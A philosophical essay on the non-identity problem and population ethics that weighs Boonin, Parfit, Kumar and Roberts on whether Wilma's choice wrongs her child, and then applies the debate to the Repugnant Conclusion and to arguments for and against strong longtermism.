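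The second objection is that Tess has her duty because she agreed to it when she took the job. Boonin adds that if Hare's two facts were enough, a doctor opening a new practice ought to choose healthy patients, since that would be better for "my patients" *de dicto*. This objection is less convincing, because the sick people the doctor turned away would still need treatment, whereas nobody loses anything if Wilma waits. Parents also seem to have duties to their children whether or not they agreed to them. At most, Hare needs to say more about where Wilma's duty comes from.

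That may be difficult, because Tess's duty has a simpler explanation than either Hare's or Boonin's. Jack and Jill are both on the road whatever Tess does, and before anyone knows who will crash, her regulations plausibly improve the prospects of each of them. We can therefore justify the regulations to every driver individually. Waiting doesn't improve Pebbles's prospects, so Wilma can't justify it to her in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit similarly worried that no familiar moral principle takes us from the claim that a choice is worse for "her child" to the conclusion that it is wrong.

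Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, goes further and denies that the disabled child and the healthy child must be two different people. Our criteria for who someone would have been are vague, and on a coarse enough view of identity, the same child could have been born either disabled or healthy, even from different reproductive cells. Pebbles would then be worse off than she could have been. Boonin has a good reply to views of this kind. Nearly everyone who condemns Wilma's choice would still condemn it on the assumption that the sighted child would have been somebody else, and a theory that treats the two children as the same person cannot explain that judgement.

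### A right to have one's interests weighed

Perhaps Wilma wrongs Pebbles without harming her. Boonin accepts that an act can wrong someone without harming them. In one of Gardner's examples, an angry police officer is about to ram your parked car and do $8,000 of damage, but steals $5,000 from the back seat instead. Boonin denies that the theft harms you, since you would otherwise have lost more, but agrees that it wrongs you, since the officer has no right to your money. In an older example from James Woodward, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but he still has a complaint about the discrimination.

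To use such examples against Boonin, we have to name a right that Wilma violates. A right not to be born blind would imply that Betty acts wrongly too. *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* (Magnusson 2018) defends the more modest view that parents wrong children by bringing them into conditions below a minimal standard of decency. But it is doubtful that Pebbles, whose life is well worth living, falls below such a standard, and Clare's child seems clearly above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the case of an enslaved couple whose children would all be slaves. If every child has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple violate it by having a child, and it seems harsh to say that they act wrongly.

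Another objection is that people who do not exist cannot have rights. *Metaphysics of the Non-existent* (Maniraj 2025), a student journal article, raises it against the solution in *A Rights-Based Solution to the Non-identity Problem* (Feng 2024). This objection need not be a serious obstacle, because Pebbles can acquire her right when she comes into existence and then complain about what Wilma did earlier.

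Rahul Kumar designed his proposal to avoid the trouble with Betty. He thinks people have a right that others recognise their vital interests and give them proper weight when making decisions. The holder of this right is "Wilma's child" *de dicto*. Wilma violates it by ignoring how much better off her child could be. Betty has no better option for her child, so she can give the child's interests full weight and still go ahead.

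Boonin asks what it could mean for "Wilma's child" to have a right, such as the right to a US passport, and finds three possibilities:

1. Whichever child Wilma has will have the right. This makes sense, but Wilma did everything she could for Pebbles, so she did not neglect Pebbles's interests.
2. The right belongs to the *position* of being Wilma's child, which either Pebbles or Rocks could fill. Wilma did fill this position badly. But a position has no feelings, preferences or interests, so it cannot have rights.
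3. The right belongs to Pebbles, but it is a right that Wilma fill the position well. Boonin finds this ad hoc. Bob has a right that Sue not read his emails, but no right that she not read those of some other stranger.

The first two readings fail for the reasons he gives. The third is not quite as strange as he suggests, since we can have a claim that others follow a fair procedure, whatever the outcome. However, the people who can complain about an unfair procedure are usually those who lost out because of it. If an employer hires someone by drawing a name from a hat, the better-qualified applicants may have a grievance, but the person who got the job does not. Pebbles is like the person who got the job, and Rocks cannot complain because Rocks does not exist.

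Even if Pebbles has such a right, Wilma could reasonably assume that Pebbles would waive it, just as a surgeon assumes that an unconscious patient would agree to an urgent operation. Kumar answers that no particular child can waive the right, because it protects "her future child" and not anyone in particular. Boonin replies that if only the one a right protects can waive it, this is presumably because only that one can hold it, in which case Pebbles doesn't hold it either. Kumar's argument requires that Pebbles can hold the right but cannot waive it, and Kumar has not explained how this is possible.

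We may also doubt that careless thinking makes an act wrong. Boonin, arguing against a different proposal, imagines a man who gives his dying daughter a kidney only because his wife would be angry if he didn't. The daughter can complain about his attitude, but she can hardly complain that it was wrong to give her the kidney.

Kumar is a contractualist, who thinks that acts are wrong when they break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Corey Katz accepts that contractualists can decide what is permissible without considering that our acts affect who will exist, but argues that whether we wrong a particular person depends on that actual person's reasons. If so, a contractualist may be able to say that Wilma acts wrongly, but not that she wrongs Pebbles. This would give up P5 and keep P4, as Parfit does.

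### The chance of existing

Tess's regulations were easy to justify because they improved every driver's prospects. Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, argues that something similar is true of large policies such as Depletion, though not of Wilma's choice. The argument begins with a case in which you are dying and a doctor gives you medicine A, which saves your life but leaves you in poor health. Medicine B would have cured you completely, but if the doctor hadn't given you A, he would have walked out in a temper and you would have died. P2 therefore implies that he hasn't harmed you. Roberts thinks this is absurd, because what matters is what the doctor *could* have done for you. She proposes that a choice harms someone only if some available alternative would have been better for that person.

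In the version closest to the non-identity problem, Warren has put a sperm cell and an egg in a dish, moments before fertilisation. For $100, he adds a chemical that will give the child, Percy, an impairment. Otherwise he would have thrown the contents away. Percy therefore owes his existence to the choice that impaired him, and his life is worth living. But Warren could also have left the dish alone, and then Percy would have been born healthy. It is very hard to believe that Warren does nothing wrong.

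Boonin agrees, and tries to reach the same verdict while keeping P2. He divides what Warren does into two choices. Warren first decides not to leave the dish alone, and then decides to add the chemical instead of throwing the contents away. The second choice harms no one, but the first harms Percy, given what it leads to, because he would otherwise have been born healthy. Whether a choice is wrong can depend on what you do next. For example, planting a bomb in your own abandoned building may be harmless unless you later lure someone inside. This defence seems successful, though slightly roundabout.

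The implications are less clear for the Risky Policy, in which we choose a source of energy whose toxic waste kills people at forty, centuries later. Polly, one of these people, would almost certainly not have existed if we had chosen the safe policy. But Roberts points out that no law of nature prevented us from adopting the safe policy in a way that still led Polly's parents to meet and conceive her at exactly the same moment, and she would then have had a longer life. So there was a third option, as in Warren's case.

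But Warren knew how to leave the dish alone, while nobody could have known how to bring about a longer life for Polly. Roberts allows that an option may not count if nobody knows how to carry it out. If you collapse on the subway and I have no idea how to perform the open-heart surgery that would save you, I do nothing wrong by calling an ambulance instead. The third option is therefore not enough by itself, and Roberts's case depends on an argument about probability.

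We naturally think that Polly was sure to exist under the risky policy and had almost no chance under the safe one. But this compares what actually happened under one policy with what we could have expected under the other. Before the choice, Polly's chance of existing was tiny under *both*. To illustrate, suppose it was one in a trillion either way, count each year of life as one unit of well-being, and count never existing as zero. Her expected well-being, which is her chance of existing multiplied by how well off she would be, was then

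- risky policy: 40 × 1/1,000,000,000,000
- safe policy: 80 × 1/1,000,000,000,000

The safe policy was twice as good a prospect for her and for everyone else in her situation. The same reasoning applies to Depletion. Before the choice, no particular person who will live after the decline was more likely to exist under Depletion than under Conservation, and each would have had a better life under Conservation.

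Wilma's case is different because waiting would leave Pebbles with no chance of existing, rather than the same tiny chance, since the egg she grew from would be gone. Pebbles's blindness is like the side effect of a fertility treatment without which she could never have been born. Roberts therefore accepts that Wilma's choice is permissible, agreeing with Boonin about Wilma but rejecting his view of the Risky Policy. Anyone who is sure that Wilma or Clare acts wrongly will need a different argument.

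According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roberts defended the argument again in 2024 and made a condition about probability an explicit part of the theory. The argument is the most promising of the four proposals for choices like Depletion, but it relies on each person having the same chance of existing under both policies. Suppose the risky policy would lead to three times as many people. Polly's chance of existing would then be roughly three times as high, and since 3 × 40 is more than 80, the risky policy would be the better prospect for her. Roberts holds that missing out on existence is a loss with no moral significance, so we could ignore the chances and ask only how well off Polly would be if she existed. That would favour the safe policy again. But we know nothing about Polly in advance that distinguishes her from anyone else who might exist, so in practice we would be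 comparing the average quality of life under the two policies, which looks very much like an impersonal principle.

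## What the dispute means for longtermism

Large policies change how many people will exist, and a few decisions may determine whether anyone exists. The total principle applies to these choices, but Parfit's Q does not, because it only compares outcomes with the same number of people.

### Adding up lives

Suppose that 10 billion people could live at a level of 100, where zero is the level at which a life stops being worth living. Their well-being adds up to 1 trillion. If 2 trillion people lived instead at a level of 1, with lives barely worth living, their well-being would add up to 2 trillion, so the total principle implies that this second outcome is better. However happy the 10 billion are, some larger number of people at level 1 would have a higher total, and this implication of the principle is called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant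 Conclusion* quotes Parfit's original wording, which begins with any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life.

Some philosophers deny that the conclusion is repugnant, but most would like to avoid it, and the obvious ways of doing so also have bad results. The average principle avoids it, but implies that if everyone's life is hellish, at −100, adding people at −90 would make things better because it would raise the average. Another proposal subtracts a fixed "critical level" from each person's well-being before adding up. If the critical level is 5, a hundred people at level 1 contribute 100 × (1 − 5) = −400, while two people in torment at −100 contribute 2 × (−100 − 5) = −210. It would then be better to create the two tormented people than the hundred whose lives are worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gustaf Arrhenius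 called this kind of result the "sadistic conclusion".

### Parfit's change of mind

In his late paper replying to Boonin, Parfit writes that he made a "bad mistake" when he first relied on impersonal principles such as Q. Many people reject these principles because they think this part of morality must be about what is good or bad *for people*. Parfit now thought he could offer an explanation of that kind.

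Parfit's explanation depends on a question he left open earlier, whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person. The usual argument against this is that a benefit must leave you better off than you would otherwise have been. Parfit replies that most benefits are good in themselves. Friendship is good without being compared with anything, whereas we can tell how good a sports team is only by comparing it with other teams. Similarly, if Sam exists and suffers for fifty years, his life is bad for him, even though never existing would not have been better for him. If a terrible life can be bad for someone in this way, it is hard to see why a happy life can't be good for someone in the same way. Following McMahan, Parfit calls this good an existential benefit.

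Parfit proposes the Wide Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less, whoever those people are. Suppose Clare has a child who gets forty good years, when she could have had a different child who would have got eighty. On this principle, her choice makes the outcome in one way worse.

Parfit contrasts this with the Weak Narrow Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse *for* people. It is weaker than the narrow telic principle because it allows that an outcome could also be worse in some other way. His Case Three shows what happens if we rely on this weaker principle alone. The numbers are the ages people live to, and a dash means the person never exists.

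| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | – | – | 120 |
| E | – | 60 | 25 | – | 85 |
| F | – | – | 30 | 10 | 40 |

D is worse than E for Kate, who loses ten years. E is not worse than D for anyone, since not existing in E is not worse for Mary. So the Weak Narrow Principle implies that D is worse than E. By the same reasoning, E is worse than F, because Ruth loses five years. If D is worse than E and E is worse than F, then D should be worse than F, even though the two people in D live three times as long in total as the two in F. Someone could resist this last step by denying that "worse than" is transitive, but the first two conclusions are already very hard to believe. The principle goes wrong because it gives no weight to anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes, such as Mary, who lives seventy years in D.

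Case Three does not refute the middle position, on which effects that are better or worse for no one count for less but still count. If we give existential benefits half weight, the 45 years by which Mary's life is longer than Ruth's count as 22.5, which is more than Kate's ten. Parfit has a different case for this view:

- In A, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- In B, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60.
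- In C, Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80.

Tom lives twenty years longer in B than in A. Dick's life in A is twenty years longer than Harry's in B, but on the middle position Tom's gain outweighs this difference, so B is better than A. But by the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Parfit concludes that the three outcomes are equally good and that existential benefits have full weight. This seems a strong argument about which outcomes are better. It is weaker as an argument about how we should act, because Parfit accepts that what we ought to do can depend on which options we have.

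The Wide Principle does little to settle the dispute with Boonin. He already grants that Wilma's choice makes things go worse, and explaining this by the benefits Rocks would have received gives Pebbles no more reason to complain. To show that the choice is wrong, Parfit still needs (F), his principle that we must not make things go much worse when we could avoid doing so at no one's expense.

### Benefits to each and benefits to all

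If "benefits people less" means that people receive a smaller total benefit, the Wide Principle implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which is why Parfit originally rejected the principle. In the later paper, he gives a two-part version, on which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more *together*, and in another way better if it benefits *each* person more.

The 2 trillion people at level 1 receive twice as much benefit in total as the 10 billion at level 100, but each person in the smaller population receives a hundred times as much. We can plausibly think that the difference per person matters more. Parfit makes the same judgement about a million people at level 1,000 and a hundred billion at level 1, where the larger population receives a hundred times as much in total.

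The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we cannot test views of this kind because they do not tell us how to balance the values they combine. Parfit says little about a choice between *N* people at level 100 and 2*N* people at level 75, where the larger population has a total 50% higher.

The missing weights are a serious problem because many ways of choosing them would still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose we score an outcome by its total plus *w* times its average. The 10 billion people then score 1 trillion + 100*w*, and *n* people at level 1 score *n* + *w*. However large *w* is, the second score is higher once *n* exceeds 1 trillion + 99*w*. To avoid this, we would have to hold that *no* increase in the total can make up for a great enough loss in the quality of each life. Parfit suggests that we could justifiably believe this too, but he presents it as a further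 belief, which the dual principle allows but does not imply.

### Better lives, or any lives at all

How much should these questions affect what we do now? Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that they bear on our most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or how someone chooses a career. The paper is also a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). It defends two claims about such decisions, where the "far future" might begin a hundred years from now:

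- *Axiological:* any option that is close to the best overall is close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.
- *Deontic:* we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

The argument for the first claim relies on the number of people who may live after us. If 10 billion people live in each of the next 10,000 centuries, there will be 100 trillion future people. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on the safety of artificial intelligence would lower the risk of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction by 1 in 100,000. That would save a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives for every $100. Spending $100 on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. These estimates are very rough, but the conclusion would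 hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

This calculation treats the loss of future lives as a loss of value, which many people doubt. If humanity dies out early, nobody exists who is worse off for never having been born. Greaves and MacAskill therefore distinguish preventing extinction from improving the lives of whoever will exist. A badly designed artificial superintelligence might leave a large population living much worse lives for a very long time. Nearly everyone can agree that preventing this would be better, even if they think adding happy people is not good in itself.

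Parfit's later view supports both improving future lives and preventing extinction, because better lives give people greater existential benefits and extinction would prevent an enormous number of these benefits. Boonin can agree that it would be far better if people in the distant future had good lives. But if Wilma's choice is not wrong, neither is choosing a future in which people are worse off. So he can accept that the far future largely determines which of our options are best, and still deny that we have to choose those options. He agrees that Pebbles's birth is a worse outcome than Rocks's, but this doesn't commit him to any view about extinction, because one child would exist either way.

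### From the best option to an obligation

Greaves and MacAskill argue for the deontic claim without assuming that we must always do what is best. They claim that we ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, our personal sacrifice would be fairly small, and no serious moral constraint rules it out. They think our most important decisions meet these conditions.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen (2019) accepts axiological longtermism but doubts that any argument of this kind can succeed. Replying to an earlier version of the paper, he first questions whether high stakes matter in the way the paper assumes. In one example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we should free him however many viewers we annoy. If they are right,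 and if enough viewers' small pleasures add up to something better than sparing Jones an hour of pain, then the value at stake can grow without limit and still not oblige us to let the match go on.

Mogensen thinks the central difficulty for longtermism is the non-identity problem. His example is Hiroko, who is in Wilma's position except that she would have to wait a year. It would be better if she waited, but he argues that she may not have to. If so, being able to give the distant future better-off people would not show that we have to do that either. Basing the axiological claim on the quality of future people's lives rather than their number made it less controversial, but it also brings us back to the choices that Boonin thinks are permissible.

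The argument that Hiroko is free to choose is the one Boonin made by combining Betty's choice of a blind child over no child with Jane's choice of no child over a sighted one. Mogensen knows that arguments of this form can fail. You may risk your life to save someone instead of keeping a lunch date, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not play video games instead of keeping the lunch date. He claims only that those who think Hiroko must wait need to explain why her case is also an exception. A sacrifice on her part can't explain it, since we can suppose that she would be equally happy with any of the options. The value of the outcome can't explain it either, because having a sighted child would plausibly also be better than having no child, and she isn't required to have a sighted child rather than none.

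One could answer that she need not have a child, but if she is going to have one, she should have the child who will be better off. This conditional obligation is like the one in Parfit's rescue case, where you need not help, but if you do, you should save both strangers. The answer describes the obligation more than it explains it, but it does show that our judgements about the three choices are consistent.

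Someone might also object that Hiroko's choice involves far less value than the future of humanity. Mogensen replies that if she may conceive without waiting once, she may presumably do so again and again, and may even decide in advance to do so. With enough repetitions, the difference in value becomes as large as we like. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because you may be free to turn down one appeal for charity without being free to turn down every appeal you will ever receive. Parfit makes a related point. He finds it fairly plausible that we ought to give smaller benefits to people who exist now instead of larger ones to future people, but warns that if each generation did this, we and our successors "might together wreck the Earth".

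Mogensen also suggests a possible explanation for Hiroko's freedom. On his Non-Requiring View, the fact that someone would have a good life can justify having a child despite the burdens on others, but it never obliges anyone to have one. Hiroko has more reason to wait, and perhaps even *ought* to, but she has no obligation to do so. A fuller version of the view does require us to avoid creating lives not worth living. This exception limits how far the view can count against longtermism, since some of the futures longtermists most want to prevent might contain many such lives.

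Greaves and MacAskill reply that the non-identity objection would prove too much. Governments clearly ought to act against climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If our effects on them could not create obligations, the main welfare-based reason for acting would not oblige us to act. This reply will persuade anyone who is more certain about climate change than about Hiroko, but not Boonin, who accepts the same kind of conclusion about the Risky Policy. The reply also doesn't show that Hiroko must wait. Roberts would say that she may conceive now, but that a better climate policy improves the prospects of each possible future person. If that argument works, it could support deontic longtermism too, as long as the policies do not change anyone's chance of existing.

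Another reply is that the debate should not be about obligation. Richard Yetter Chappell makes it in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, an essay directed at Charlotte Unruh, who holds that our duty to help others is limited and leaves us free to choose among good causes. Chappell thinks that a good person wants to know what there is most reason to do, not just how to avoid wrongdoing. If the "ought" in deontic longtermism refers to what there is most reason to do, Mogensen's view seems compatible with it, because he agrees that Hiroko has more reason to wait. But this conclusion is weaker than a claim about obligation, because a government that ignored the far future would be making a worse choice than it could but might still be doing nothing wrong.

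Chappell also argues that we aren't free to refuse to help when helping requires no sacrifice. If your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person, it would be indecent not to press it. This is surely right, but the drowning person already exists and will die without your help, so we can't infer from this case what Hiroko should do.

### If nobody came after us

Parfit imagined a discovery that would let us live for a thousand years but leave us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. This outcome is worse for nobody, so the narrow principles imply that it is not a worse outcome and that nobody acts wrongly. Parfit thought that we would be wrong to choose it and that it would be very much worse, because our successors could achieve so much in the next million or billion years.

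The Wide Principle can explain why the outcome is worse, since our long lives would benefit people far less than humanity's survival would. It is less clear why the choice would be wrong. (F) applies only when some other act would be worse for no one, and here having children would shorten each of our lives by around nine hundred years. Someone could accept everything in Parfit's reply to Boonin and still think it permissible for us to keep those years.

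Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What We Owe to Future People* (2024), approaches extinction as a contractualist, like Kumar. People who will never exist cannot reject principles, so causing extinction is not wrong just because it prevents further happy lives. It can be wrong because of what it does to people who do exist, for example by killing them early or filling their lives with dread. But there seems to be nothing wrong with a generation freely and painlessly choosing to be the last. Finneron-Burns also denies that we must keep humanity going to make our ancestors' sacrifices more worthwhile.

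Parfit took seriously the idea that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone, but he replied that morality is about more than avoiding complaints. We can avoid giving anyone a complaint by doing nothing, but we can give people reasons to be grateful only by doing something good for them. People with good lives have reason to be grateful that they exist.

Boonin, perhaps surprisingly, does not side with Finneron-Burns. In Tim Mulgan's Starship case, someone fails to prevent human extinction. Mulgan argued that Boonin can't explain why this is wrong without also concluding that Wilma acts wrongly. Boonin replies that it is wrong not to prevent the destruction of something of great value when you can do so with relatively little sacrifice, and that the human species has great value. Wilma destroys nothing by having Pebbles instead of Rocks, so these claims don't imply that she acts wrongly.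 He adds that both claims are plausible apart from this case, so they pass his own test of independence.

Mulgan's own explanation is rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He argues that where extinction is a danger, these rules would give people much less freedom to decide which children to have, so Wilma would have to wait to conceive. Boonin objects that such rules would also restrict what we buy, what we study and how much we rest, since these choices could affect the survival of the species too. We would then almost never be free to do something less than ideal for future people just because we wanted to.

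Boonin admits that his answer to Starship is incompatible with P5. He thinks P5 is still true enough for the argument about Wilma, because the exception concerns destruction. We often treat destroying something valuable differently from failing to create it. For example, it would be wrong to let a great painting burn when you could easily save it, but not wrong to leave one unpainted. But Boonin can no longer defend P5 by claiming that every wrong act needs a victim. Parfit could ask why the value of the species can make an act wrong when a great loss of well-being cannot.

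Boonin's exception also gives longtermists less than they want. Greaves and MacAskill turned to improving future lives because the value of preventing extinction was more controversial, but for Boonin, preventing extinction is the aim that can be obligatory. Even so, his two claims require us to save humanity only when doing so takes little sacrifice, and they do not make the obligation any stronger if trillions of people might live after us instead of billions. They would not forbid the thousand-year lives, because giving those up would be a large sacrifice. They might, however, forbid some policies that his main argument permits, such as using a cheap source of energy that ruined the world's forests and coral reefs, because this would destroy things of great value regardless of who was alive.
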